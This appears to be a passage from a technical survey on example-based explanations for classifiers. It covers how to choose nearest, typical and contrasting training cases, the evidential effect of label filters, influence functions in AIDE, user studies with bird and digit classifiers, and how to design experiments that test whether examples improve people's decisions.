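A developer who shows examples from the predicted class must choose between those nearest to the query case and typical ones, called prototypes. The nearest examples make the prediction look as plausible as the pool allows, because they are chosen for their resemblance to the query case. Prototypes are chosen without regard to the query case, so a resemblance to them is stronger evidence for the prediction. But many correctly classified cases are unusual members of their class, and prototypes will make those predictions look doubtful. For instance, a user who can compare a penguin only with sparrows and robins might reject the correct answer "bird".

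Some evidence suggests that people think about classes in terms of typical members. Delaney and colleagues showed 42 people handwritten digits that a network had misread, such as a 5 that it took for a 3, and asked them to edit each image so that the network would read it correctly. Many algorithms would look for the smallest edit that changes the prediction, but people made larger, meaningful changes, and the results were closer to prototypes of the correct digit. This suggests that typical members are a natural way to explain what a 5 should look like, although the participants were correcting known mistakes, not looking for them.

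One example per class can work almost as well as several. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to judge whether two photographs show the same species of bird, and used its scores to revise another classifier's predictions. Comparing each input with two or three photographs per species instead of one raised accuracy only from 88.59 to 88.83 per cent. A person may gain more than a program from extra photographs, because they show which features vary within the class. A beginner who sees only one male bird could mistake its plumage for a feature of the whole species. But each additional neighbour is less similar to the query case than the last, and adds to the risk of showing a wrong label.

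### Membership by true label or by prediction

"Members of class A" can mean the cases whose true label is A or the cases that the model classifies as A. Jin and colleagues use the prediction, both for typical examples, which must share the query case's prediction, and for counterfactual ones, which must not. In the legal setting, membership depends on the recorded outcome. The choice already changes the display when a system shows two neighbours of (5, 5), which the invented model classifies as A:

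| Which cases the search allows | Two nearest | True labels | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label A | a1, a2 | A, A | A, A |
| Prediction A | b1, a1 | B, A | A, A |
| Both true label A and prediction A | a1, a2 | A, A | A, A |
| Any | b1, a1 | B, A | A, A |

Case b1, which the model misclassifies, passes a filter on predictions but not a filter on true labels.

The filter on predictions fits the user's problem better than the other filter, provided the display includes the true labels. The user knows that the model predicted A for this case and wants to know whether that is correct. Nearby cases that also received the prediction A show whether it was correct for them, because their true labels are known, and in this example one of the two was a B.

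If the display instead filters examples by true label and includes the model's predictions, the user can see how many of the nearby As the model classified correctly. If it classified some of them as B, that would show that the model misses some As, which is a poor reason to doubt it when it predicts A.

Filtering by predicted class hides nearby examples that the model correctly assigns to another class. With two examples, the filtered and unfiltered searches give the same result. With four, the unfiltered search adds a2 and b2, while the search limited to predictions of A adds a2 and a3. The filtered search leaves out b2, a B that the model classifies correctly, so the user sees the model's nearby mistakes but not where class B begins. If the examples come from a training set that the model fits perfectly, neither filter can reveal a mistake.

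### Why filtered labels always agree

The main weakness of normative examples appears when a system shows only cases whose true label equals the prediction. Every label in the display then agrees with the model. This happens when the prediction is right, and it happens just as surely when the prediction is wrong, because the filter guarantees it. For any number of examples:

P(all labels agree | prediction right) = P(all labels agree | prediction wrong) = 1

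Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds that the prediction is right:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | prediction right) / P(evidence | prediction wrong)

With the filter, the fraction is 1 / 1, so the odds do not change, however many labels agree.

Labels from an unfiltered search can change the odds. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time. Near a right prediction, each neighbour's true label agrees with the prediction with a probability of 90 per cent, and near a wrong one, with a probability of 60 per cent. If the two neighbours' labels are independent of each other, these invented figures give:

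| True labels of two unfiltered neighbours | Probability if the prediction is right | Probability if it is wrong | Chance that the prediction is right, given these labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the prediction | 81% | 36% | 90% |
| One agrees | 18% | 48% | 60% |
| Neither agrees | 1% | 16% | 20% |

The odds that the model is right are 4 to 1 before seeing any labels. If neither label agrees, they become 4 × 0.01 / 0.16, or 1 to 4, which is a 20 per cent chance that the model is right. Users of the filtered display would always see two agreeing labels, so they should stay at 80 per cent. Those who do not know about the filter may interpret these labels using the first row of the table and raise their confidence to 90 per cent, which would leave them worse off than if they had seen no labels.

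Such a filter tends to remove misclassified neighbours, which helped people catch errors in the experiment by Chen, Liao and colleagues.

In the filtered display, the user can judge the prediction only by how closely the examples resemble the query case. If the nearest member of the predicted class looks nothing like the query case, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction. But resemblance to one class is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the case resembles the others. For example, case a1 is 1 unit from (5, 5), which seems close, but b1 is only half a unit away.

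Resemblance also tends to be high for wrong predictions, since a model usually mistakes a B for an A because the B has features the model associates with As. A search in the model's own embedding will then find As that share these misleading features. To measure how serious this is, a developer can record the distance from each held-out case to the nearest member of its predicted class, then compare the distances for right and wrong predictions. If the two sets of distances mostly overlap, resemblance is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

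Label errors make the problem worse, because a search limited to one label can pick out mislabelled cases. If the model predicts A for a case that is really a B, the nearest examples labelled A may be mislabelled Bs. These will look very similar to the query case, and their labels will support the wrong answer.

One simple remedy is to keep the filter but state which cases it skipped. For (5, 5), the display could show a1 and a2 with a note that they are the second and third nearest cases and that the nearest has the label B. The note restores the information the filter removed and takes less space than another picture.

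Another remedy is to drop the filter and summarise a larger number of neighbours. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues designed an interface for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It shows a recording's nearest neighbours both individually and in aggregate, and lets the user edit the recording to see how the output changes. Counting the neighbours' true labels is useful only without the filter, which would make those labels all the same.

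An unfiltered search can still fail to reveal a wrong prediction. If the model's embedding places a B deep among the As, all of its nearest neighbours may be As even without a filter. Their labels will then agree with the wrong prediction, as in the first row of the table. This happens for 36 per cent of the wrong predictions in that example.

### Accepting the wrong species

Identifying birds is a hard test for normative examples because many species look alike. Nguyen and colleagues report the result of one such test, which Taesiri and colleagues ran in 2022 with photographs from CUB-200, a collection of nearly 12,000 images of 200 species. Users saw a photograph, the model's predicted species and examples from that species alone, then accepted or rejected the prediction. They accepted 81.5 per cent of the wrong predictions.

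Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to examples that looked deceptively similar to the bird in the photograph. In one of their illustrations, the model wrongly predicts a Caspian tern, and the example Caspian terns look much like the photographed bird. A user who sees no other species for comparison has little reason to reject the prediction. In a later experiment, they found that people judged predictions more accurately when the examples came from several species.

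When people accept 81.5 per cent of a model's wrong predictions, their checking can improve little on the model. One of the classifiers that Taesiri's team trained on these birds was right for 85.8 per cent of test images. Suppose people accepted all of its right predictions and 81.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, they would accept 858 right ones and about 116 wrong ones, so 88.1 per cent of the accepted predictions would be right, just over two percentage points more than without checking. The gain would be smaller if people also rejected some right predictions.

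The figure does not by itself show that the examples caused the errors. With 200 bird species in the task, people who can't tell one tern from another might accept most predictions whatever the display contains. Only a comparison with people who saw no examples could show whether the examples added to the errors.

But lack of knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 349 people in total, using a classifier of handwritten digits. The explanations came from a "twin" system, which pairs a neural network with a program that retrieves similar past cases. People who saw these cases judged the network's mistakes to be more correct than other participants did, even though almost any adult can read a digit. A badly written 5 may look like a reasonable 3 when it is shown next to several 3s of a similar shape. The experiments tested the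 effect of showing similar cases in general, not of choosing them from the predicted class, but they suggest that examples can make an error seem more acceptable as well as help people notice it.

### Teaching a class and exposing a poor match

Normative examples work better when the user wants to learn what a class looks like. A trainee who reads "Caspian tern" for the first time needs to see some Caspian terns, and the pictures are useful even if the bird in the query photograph is another species. The developer should select the pictures by true label, because the trainee would learn the wrong thing from a misclassified bird. The display should also present the pictures as examples of the species, not as support for the prediction.

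Choosing the examples carefully seems to matter most when the classes are unfamiliar. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) tested a method that selects examples according to what a learner would be likely to infer from them. When 37 people chose between examples that the method rated as helpful and random ones, they preferred the helpful ones only 53 per cent of the time. Another 37 people chose between examples rated as helpful and unhelpful, and they preferred the helpful ones 64 per cent of the time. In both groups, the preference was stronger for categories that people did not know well. People do not always learn most from the examples they prefer, but the pattern is plausible because someone who already knows what a category looks like has little to learn from better examples of it.

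Examples can also help explain a mistake after the fact, as they did in the QuickDraw display. Once the true label is known, a system can show correct examples of that class for the user to compare with the case the model got wrong. It cannot do this before then, because choosing those examples requires knowing that the prediction was wrong and what the right answer was.

Normative examples can also reveal that a prediction is far off. If the network had classified the avocado as a helicopter, a row of helicopters would have made the error obvious. The invented model gives a less extreme example. It predicts A for the input (11, 0) because the sum is 11, but the nearest case with the true label A is a1, about 8.5 units away. By comparison, a1 was only 1 unit from (5, 5). A user who saw a1 next to (11, 0), with the distance, could tell that the pool contains no case with the true label A that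 is much like this input.

Examples from the predicted class can help a user spot a wrong prediction only if the user can see how they differ from the input. A layperson may not notice that two chest X-rays differ in the one respect that matters, and differences that are visible in a picture are hard to see in a list of raw numbers. A display can help by showing whether the nearest example is unusually far from the input, for example by stating that 95 per cent of the model's correct predictions of this class had a closer example. A poor match still does not identify the right class, and the prediction may be correct, because an unusual member of the class can be just as far from its nearest example.

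## Showing examples from other classes

A user needs at least one comparative example, a similar case from another class, to see whether the query case fits that class better than the predicted one. The example can only come from one class when there are two in total, but with 200 bird species the developer has to decide which of the other 199 to show.

### Which other classes to show

The simplest choice is the second most probable class, the one the model ranks just below its prediction. The system shows the nearest case from that class. Nguyen and colleagues report how often the right species is among the top few classes for a bird classifier that is right about 86 per cent of the time. The last column follows from their figures:

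| Most probable classes shown | Includes the right species, all photographs | Includes the right species, wrong predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 68% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 90% |

When this classifier is wrong, an example from its second-choice class shows the right species only about half the time. Showing one example from each of the top five classes includes the right species for most errors, but gives the user more to compare.

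The third option ignores the model's ranking and shows the nearest case whose true label differs from the prediction. This search needs no probabilities and can find a case from a class that the model ranked very low. It is also the option most likely to show a mislabelled case, because it searches every other class for the closest match.

In all three options, a comparative example has a different label from the prediction even when the prediction is right, so the label alone is not evidence of a mistake. The user has to compare how closely the query case resembles each class, so the display should normally include examples from the predicted class too.

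A display that covers several classes could also leave out the model's prediction, as Liu, Tian and colleagues did in their experiment with insects and X-rays. The same choice arises in protocols that set out evidence for and against a diagnosis. Leaving out the prediction stops people from simply accepting it, but they also lose the benefit of a model that may be better at the task than they are. To match the bird classifier's accuracy, people choosing among its top five species would need to pick the right one in 88 per cent of the cases where the five included it, which few beginners could do.

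Showing the classes in random order also helps to hide the prediction. If they appear in order of probability, users will soon learn that the first is the model's answer.

### A misclassified neighbour or a correctly classified one

In the invented example, the nearest comparative example for (5, 5) is b1 if the system goes by true labels and b2 if it goes by predictions:

| | b1, at (5.5, 5) | b2, at (8, 5) |
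|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query case | 0.5 | 3 |
| True label | B | B |
| Model's prediction | A | B |
| What it teaches | The model took a very similar B for an A | The model recognises a B with a much higher x1 |

Both rules are in current use. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the rule based on labels, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) describes a method that uses the one based on predictions.

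Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, require the example to have a different prediction and to be correctly classified. They argue that the model's predictions are more justified around such a case, and that the case is more likely to remain a valid contrast if a new model replaces the old one. They compare this with the What-If Tool, an interactive program that searches all training cases for the nearest one with a different prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. Suppose the pool also had an A at (7, 6). Its coordinates sum to 13, so the model would misclassify it as B. It is about 2.2 units from the query case, closer than b2, so the What-If Tool would select it and show the user an A as the contrast to a prediction of A. NICE would exclude this case because the model misclassifies it.

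The same condition also rules out b1, the only labelled case that casts doubt on the prediction for (5, 5). This suits NICE, which is meant to explain what would change the model's output. But someone deciding whether to accept the prediction needs b1 more, shown with both its label and the model's prediction for it. Case b2 is less useful because it shows only that the model can recognise a B farther from the query case.

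On a training set that the model fits perfectly, all these rules select the same case, so a developer who wants cases like b1 usually has to search held-out data.

### Real contrasts and generated ones

A generated counterfactual such as (6.01, 6.01) is much closer to the query case than b2, but it has no observed label. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives an example where the difference could matter a great deal. An app predicts that a man who weighs 80 kilograms and has drunk six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit for driving. The contrasting case is a man with the same profile who drank the same amount over an hour and a half and was under the limit.

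If the second man is real, somebody may have measured the alcohol in his breath, but if a program invented him, "under the limit" is only the app's prediction. An app that overestimates how fast the body clears alcohol would make the same mistake about the invented man as about the user, who might then drive home too early. A real drinker who had taken an hour and a half and still tested over the limit could reveal the mistake.

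Real cases that differ in only one or two ways are hard to find. Keane and Smyth also describe a poor contrast, a woman who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. She was under the limit, but she differs from the man on four features, so the user can't tell which mattered. Keane and Smyth call a contrast good if it differs on at most two features. They compared pairs of cases on opposite sides of a class boundary in 20 widely used datasets, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1 per cent of the pairs met that standard.

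The count treats 80 and 80.1 kilograms as different, although good contrasts remained rare when the researchers allowed differences of 1 per cent. It also measures the share of pairs that are good contrasts, not the share of query cases that lack one. In the blood alcohol dataset, only 1.5 per cent of pairs were good contrasts, but that is about 285,000 pairs among 9,291 cases. Those pairs could be spread across most of the cases, or nearly all of them could come from a small group. In most of the other datasets, the share of pairs rounds to zero, and few cases can have a good contrast.

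Some methods combine the two approaches. Brughmans and colleagues start with the query case and copy in features from its nearest correctly classified contrast, one at a time, until the prediction changes. With the drinkers, copying only the woman's three hours might be enough, giving a man who drank six units over three hours on an empty stomach. This case is easier to understand than the woman's record, but no measurement applies to it because it mixes two records. A display could show the real neighbour's measured outcome next to the generated case and label the generated outcome as a prediction.

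### Improving a classifier with one example per class

PCNN, short for "probable-class nearest neighbours", is the method of Nguyen and colleagues for showing one example from each of the most probable classes. They also used these examples to correct the classifier itself, without retraining it. For each of the ten most probable classes, their program finds the training image closest to the query image in the classifier's embedding. A second network, the comparator, looks at the two images together and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to show the same class. The program then multiplies the two numbers and ranks the classes again:

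new score = classifier's probability × comparator's score

In one of the paper's illustrations, the photograph shows a lazuli bunting, but the classifier's first choice is an indigo bunting:

| Species | Classifier's probability | Comparator's score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 24% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 16% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The lazuli bunting moves from third place to first.

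The comparator learns from pairs of training images, some from the same class and some from different classes. When the different-class pairs used random bird species, most were easy to tell apart, and re-ranking gave an accuracy of 86.55 per cent. Accuracy rose to 88.59 per cent when the pairs instead used the species that the classifier ranked as most probable.

Re-ranking improved all ten classifiers in the main test:

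| Images | Classifiers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | the strongest | 85.83% | 88.59% |
| Birds, 200 species | three weaker ones | 60.22% to 62.98% | 71.09% to 74.59% |
| Cars, 196 models | three | 82.99% to 89.73% | 86.02% to 91.06% |
| Dogs, 120 breeds | three | 78.75% to 85.82% | 79.58% to 86.31% |

Ranking the classes by the comparator's score alone, rather than by the product, lowered accuracy for all three dog classifiers, in one case from 78.75 to 75.34 per cent. Ranking the bird classes by cosine similarity in the embedding gave an accuracy of only 60.20 per cent, compared with 87.72 per cent for the comparator's scores alone. An embedding that supports an accurate classifier can therefore still be a poor guide to which of several plausible species a photograph matches best.

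The gains don't show that the retrieved examples contain information a person could use, because the comparator is a second trained network with its own knowledge of birds. The comparator trained alongside the strongest classifier raised the accuracy of the three weaker classifiers by about 20 percentage points, even though it had not learned from their predictions. The exact examples also seem to matter little. When the researchers deleted a random two thirds of the images available for retrieval, accuracy on birds fell only from 88.43 to 88.19 per cent.

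The method is slow because the comparator runs ten times for each photograph. Processing 1,000 photographs took 64.6 seconds, compared with 8.8 seconds for the classifier alone. Skipping species with a probability below 1 per cent reduced the comparisons to about 2.5 per photograph. This cut the time to 29 seconds and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

### People judging birds with PCNN

Nguyen and colleagues then showed the examples to 60 volunteers from their institution who were not bird experts. Each volunteer saw 30 photographs with the re-ranked model's predictions and had to say whether each prediction was correct. The photographs came from a pool of 300 correct and 300 wrong predictions. One group saw the five nearest images from the predicted species, while the other saw one image from each of the five most probable species.

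| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% of 525 | 49.31% of 404 |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% of 465 | 79.78% of 406 |
| All judgments correct | 54.55% of 990 | 64.58% of 810 |

(The main text gives the group sizes as 33 and 27, and the appendix as 35 and 25. The numbers of judgments fit 33 and 27.)

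The overall gain of 10 points combines a gain of 27 points on wrong predictions with a loss of 11 points on right ones. A little of the overall gain is due to chance, because the group that saw only the predicted species happened to get more of the wrong predictions, which were harder to judge. If both groups had seen equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, the gain would have been about 8 points.

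People who saw several species accepted correct predictions 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 13 points for the other group. This suggests they were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of every prediction. They still accepted half of the wrong predictions.

Half the predictions in the study were wrong, but this model is normally wrong about 11 per cent of the time. Suppose people rejected right and wrong predictions at the same rates in ordinary use. Out of 1,000 predictions, they would reject the following numbers:

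| | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected, out of 114 | 25 | 56 |
| Right predictions rejected, out of 886 | 80 | 179 |
| All judgments correct | 83% | 76% |

With examples from several species, users would catch 31 more errors than with examples from the predicted species alone, but they would also reject 99 more right predictions. They would therefore be less accurate by the study's own measure. Accepting every prediction would be more accurate than using either display, at 89 per cent. On these figures, the five-species display is better than the single-species one only if the model is wrong more than about 29 per cent of the time, or if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right prediction. In medicine, missing an error often would be that much worse, particularly if rejection only means that a second doctor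 looks at the case.

The sample screens in the appendix show the model's confidence in its prediction, so people in both groups had another clue besides the examples. Because both groups saw examples, the study can't show how either would have done with the prediction alone.

### The four groups in AIDE

AIDE, the method of Nematov and colleagues for choosing influential training cases, also uses both sides of the class boundary. It sorts training cases by whether their label matches the prediction and by whether their influence is positive or negative. If the prediction is A and the other class is B, the groups are:

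| | Positive influence | Negative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Label A | Support: why it is A | Oppose by contrast: why it might not be A |
| Label B | Support by contrast: why it is not B | Oppose: why it might be B |

The paper also describes the first row as cases with the same label as the query case. That label differs from the predicted class whenever the prediction is wrong. The table uses the predicted class because a new case has no true label, and because this reading fits the paper's example of a wrong prediction.

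That example is a photograph of a fish that the model took for a dog. Most of the supporting images showed dogs with people, and the opposing images showed fish with people. The fish in the "support by contrast" group appeared without people. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to associate people with dogs, and they found other misclassified photographs of fish that also included people. The supporting images alone might have suggested this, but comparing the groups makes the pattern much easier to see.

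AIDE chooses which groups to show according to the user's purpose. It shows all four when the user is investigating a wrong prediction. For an ambiguous case, it shows Support and Oppose, which give the arguments for each class. When the user wants to understand a correct prediction, it shows Support and Support by contrast.

This works for a developer who already has the true label. A doctor or loan officer who is still trying to find out whether the prediction is right can't choose between "correct" and "wrong" as the purpose. If they chose "correct" because the prediction looked plausible, they wouldn't see either group of opposing cases, which might have changed their mind. The ambiguous setting is therefore the sensible default until the true label is known.

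Within each group, AIDE first discards cases whose influence is not extreme. It keeps those that lie more than three interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles, where the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of all the scores. It then looks for the small set of cases with the highest total:

total = Σ(0.2 × size of influence + 0.8 × closeness) + 0.5 × diversity

Closeness is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the training case and the query case. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen cases, so near-duplicates lower the total. Trying every possible set would take too long, so the program adds one case at a time, always the one that raises the total most.

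### How the assumed label changes influence

With two classes, assuming the other label reverses the sign of every influence score and multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The lemma in the AIDE paper gives that factor. Let p be the probability that the model gives the positive class. If that class is true, the loss is −log p, which changes with p at the rate −1/p. If the negative class is true, the loss is −log(1 − p), which changes at the rate 1/(1 − p). Everything else in the influence formula stays the same, so dividing one rate by the other gives:

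influence if positive is true = −((1 − p)/p) × influence if negative is true

Suppose the positive class is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The factor is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, so a training case with an influence of 0.9 under the negative label has an influence of −0.1 under the positive one. If the model gives the true class a probability of only 0.1, the factor is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the influence under the positive label is −8.1. Training cases can therefore have very large negative influence when the model is confidently wrong.

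The factor doesn't change the ranking by size of influence, but it can change which examples AIDE chooses. Closeness and diversity stay between 0 and 1, while influence has no fixed scale. When the model is confidently wrong, influence can outweigh closeness in the total, even though influence has a smaller weight, unless the program first rescales the scores, which the formula doesn't include.

### When a case from another class supports the prediction

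It may seem odd that a training case labelled B can support a prediction of A. Logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, shows when this can happen. Let x be the list of features of a training case, y its label (1 or 0) and p the probability that the model gives to label 1. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and p changes with the model's parameters at the rate p(1 − p)x. Multiplying the two gives the gradient:

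g = (p − y) × x

The same holds for the query case, with x_t, y_t and p_t. Putting both gradients into the influence formula from the section on finding examples gives:

influence = (p_t − y_t)(p − y) × (x_tᵀ H⁻¹ x)

The term p − y is negative if the label is 1 and positive if it is 0, so the product of the first two terms is positive if the two labels match and negative if they differ. The last term is the product of the two inputs, weighted by the inverse Hessian. A case with a different label therefore supports the prediction only when this weighted product is negative.

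For example, suppose a query case has the assumed label 1 and the model gives that label a probability of 0.8. The first term is then −0.2. A training case has the label 0, and the model gives it a probability of 0.3 of being a 1, so the second term is 0.3. Multiplying the two terms gives −0.06. If the weighted product is 2, the influence is −0.12 and the training case opposes the prediction. If it is −2, the influence is 0.12 and the training case supports the prediction.

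Influence functions can show that a training example harms the prediction for an input of its own class. Without the Hessian in the formula, they could not show this for inputs with no negative features, because the dot product of two such inputs can't be negative. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) demonstrates this with a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When the Hessian was left out, every training 7 seemed to help the model classify a test 7, and every training 1 seemed to harm. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s.

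The Hessian can make the weighted product negative even for inputs that look similar. Suppose its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are 0.9, which can happen when two features usually rise and fall together. Let the query case be (1, 0.5) and the training case (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, but the weighted product is:

(0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 × (1 + 0.25)) / 0.19 ≈ −0.66

One case has more of the first feature and the other has more of the second, a difference that the rest of the training data hardly covers. Training on the second case as a 0 teaches the model to separate the two features, which makes it more confident that the first case is a 1.

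An identical input with the other label always opposes the prediction, because the weighted product of an input with itself is always positive. With the Hessian in this example, any differently labelled case with a cosine similarity above 0.9 must oppose it too.

This conflicts with AIDE's requirement that examples be close to the query case. Nematov and colleagues describe the "support by contrast" group as similar to nearest counterfactuals, but the nearest cases from the other class will usually be in "oppose". In a logistic regression trained on data like the invented example, a B as close to (5, 5) as b1 would probably oppose the prediction of A. AIDE would then leave b1 out of the display for a "correct" prediction and instead show a B that supports the prediction partly because it is less like the query case.

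Koh and Liang found something similar with photographs of dogs and fish. They trained only the last layer of a large neural network, which amounts to logistic regression on the embedding. Some of the training images that most helped the network recognise one fish were of dogs whose embeddings were very different from the fish's. The formula no longer holds exactly for networks with more trainable layers, but closeness and helpful contrast are likely to conflict there too.

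The closeness term can only select the nearest cases within each group, so a developer who wants the nearest case from the other class should search for it directly, regardless of its influence.

### Tests of AIDE

Nematov and colleagues tested AIDE with three planted rules, including the one about French messages from their study of class outliers. Each rule had some exceptions. For instance, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 of them spam and 22 not spam. For a new French message, the supporting examples should be French messages that follow the rule, and the opposing ones should be French messages that break it. The scores are the shares of examples that meet this standard:

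| Rule | AIDE, following / breaking | Influence functions, following / breaking |
|---|---|---|
| French messages are spam | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Short messages with a question mark are spam | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.74 |
| Messages with four digits in a row are not spam | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.86 |

AIDE was clearly better on the second rule and only slightly better, if at all, on the others. Part of its advantage may come from restricting each group to one label and favouring similar messages. An ordinary similarity search among the messages with each label might also find many French ones, but the comparison didn't include one.

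They also tested whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. AIDE did about as well on this test as RelatIF, the method with the least overlap in the outlier study. The other three methods did worse.

The user study asked 33 volunteers, from master's students to professors, to rate one example for each of the three purposes. Twenty-nine found the examples relevant to the purpose, although a later summary by Nematov puts the figure at 100 per cent. Thirty-two agreed that the contrast between groups improved their understanding, and one was neutral. The researchers did not compare AIDE with other methods, fearing that participants would guess which answers they wanted. The ratings therefore show that people liked the groups, but not that AIDE helps more than a simpler display or helps anyone make better decisions.

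### Extra reading, surprising matches and unnecessary doubt

More groups also mean more work for the user. In the AIDE study, about 90 per cent of participants found the explanation of the correct prediction clear when it showed two groups of images, while about three quarters found the explanation of the wrong prediction clear when it showed all four. The photographs also differed, so the number of groups may not be the only reason for the gap.

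Examples from other classes can also surprise people, as they may have done in the QuickDraw experiment. A strange match can be a useful sign that the model has learned the wrong features, but it can also appear just because the system has to show five classes every time. The bird classifier gave a probability of at least 1 per cent to only about 2.5 species per photograph, so on average at least half the species in a fixed display of five would have a probability below 1 per cent.

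These extra species may partly explain why people in the PCNN study rejected correct predictions more often. Each image shows another bird that looks somewhat like the one in the photograph, and a beginner can't easily tell which differences matter.

Examples can help people catch wrong predictions without making them doubt right ones. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 people on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they didn't know. Everyone saw three examples, all from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest examples, and the other saw examples chosen because they resembled a typical member of the class in the parts of the image that mattered most. People who saw the typical examples rated wrong predictions as less correct (2.49 compared with 2.83, on a scale from 1 to 5). The two groups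 rated right predictions almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35.

The effect was modest, and it was on ratings rather than on decisions to accept or reject a prediction. But the result suggests that a developer could combine the two approaches by showing a typical member of the predicted class and the nearest case from one or two other likely classes. A minimum probability for these other classes, such as the 1 per cent that Nguyen and colleagues used to save computing time, would exclude the least plausible ones. However, when the model is very confident and wrong, the correct class may fall below the minimum, and the user will see no example of it.

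## Testing whether examples improve decisions

Researchers need experiments to find out whether people decide better with examples, even when a display looks sensible, such as one that pairs a typical member of the predicted class with the nearest case from another class. In these experiments, people judge predictions whose true labels the researchers already know. The results have been conflicting. People became more accurate in some experiments, but in others they followed more wrong advice or said that the examples confused them.

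### Which displays to compare

Someone who sees a labelled example next to a prediction has several things that a person working alone doesn't: the prediction, another case to look at, the resemblance between the two cases, and the label. An experiment can separate these by changing one thing from each group to the next:

| Group | What people see besides the query case | What the comparison with the group above measures |
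|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – |
| 2 | The model's prediction | The effect of the prediction |
| 3 | The same, plus random other cases and the model's predictions for them | The effect of having more to look at |
| 4 | The same, with similar cases instead of random ones | The effect of similarity |
| 5 | The same, plus the true labels of the similar cases | The effect of the labels |

A rival explanation, such as feature scores, needs its own group to compare with group 2.

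Without group 2, researchers can credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when the system also highlighted the parts of the scan that most influenced its prediction. The prediction accounts for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the remaining 0.8 is not statistically significant.

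Groups 4 and 5 must see the same cases, and the search that finds them must ignore the true labels. If the search returned only cases with true label A, people in group 4 who worked this out would know the labels without seeing them.

Researchers should randomly assign people to groups, use the same query cases in every group, and take those cases from held-out data with well-checked labels. They can also ask each person to decide before seeing the display and again afterwards, to find out which decisions it changed. The drawback is that some people will stick to their first answer.

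### Why the model's accuracy in the test matters

Suppose that users of format X accept 95 per cent of the model's right predictions and reject 20 per cent of its wrong ones. Users of format Y accept 85 per cent of the right ones and reject 45 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of predictions they judge correctly depends on m, the model's accuracy on the test cases:

correct judgments = m × (share of right predictions accepted) + (1 − m) × (share of wrong predictions rejected)

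| Model's accuracy | Format X | Format Y | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% | 50% |
| 71% | 74% | 74% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 81% | 90% |

Format Y is better by 7.5 points if half the predictions are wrong, and X is better by 6.5 points if one in ten is. The formats tie when X's total advantage on right predictions equals Y's total advantage on wrong ones. If m is the share of predictions that are right, this happens when 0.10 × m = 0.25 × (1 − m), so m is about 71 per cent. Two teams could therefore test the same two formats on the same kind of people and recommend different ones, just because one team included more wrong predictions.

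Comparing both formats with the last column shows that, above 80 per cent model accuracy, people would make fewer errors by accepting every prediction than by using either format. As with the bird displays, checking can still be worthwhile if missing an error is bad enough. Out of 1,000 predictions by a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, users of X reject 45 right predictions and accept 80 wrong ones, while users of Y reject 135 right ones and accept 55 wrong ones. Choosing Y over X therefore prevents 25 wrong acceptances but causes 90 more needless rejections, which is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance is more than 3.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. X is better than accepting everything if a wrong acceptance is more than 2.25 times as bad.

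Researchers often add extra errors to a test so that it has enough wrong predictions to detect a difference between groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between rejecting 20 and 45 per cent of wrong predictions, each group must make about 50 independent decisions on wrong predictions. Decisions by the same person are not independent, since some people are more suspicious than others. If each person judges ten wrong predictions and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 100. Without added errors, a group using a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would have to judge about 1,000 predictions to see 100 wrong ones.

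Adding errors does no harm if the researchers report the two rates separately, because a reader can then put the real accuracy into the formula. This calculation is valid only if people would accept and reject predictions at the same rates when errors are rare. People who see an error in every second case may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so a second, smaller test at the realistic error rate is worthwhile.

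### Following right and wrong advice

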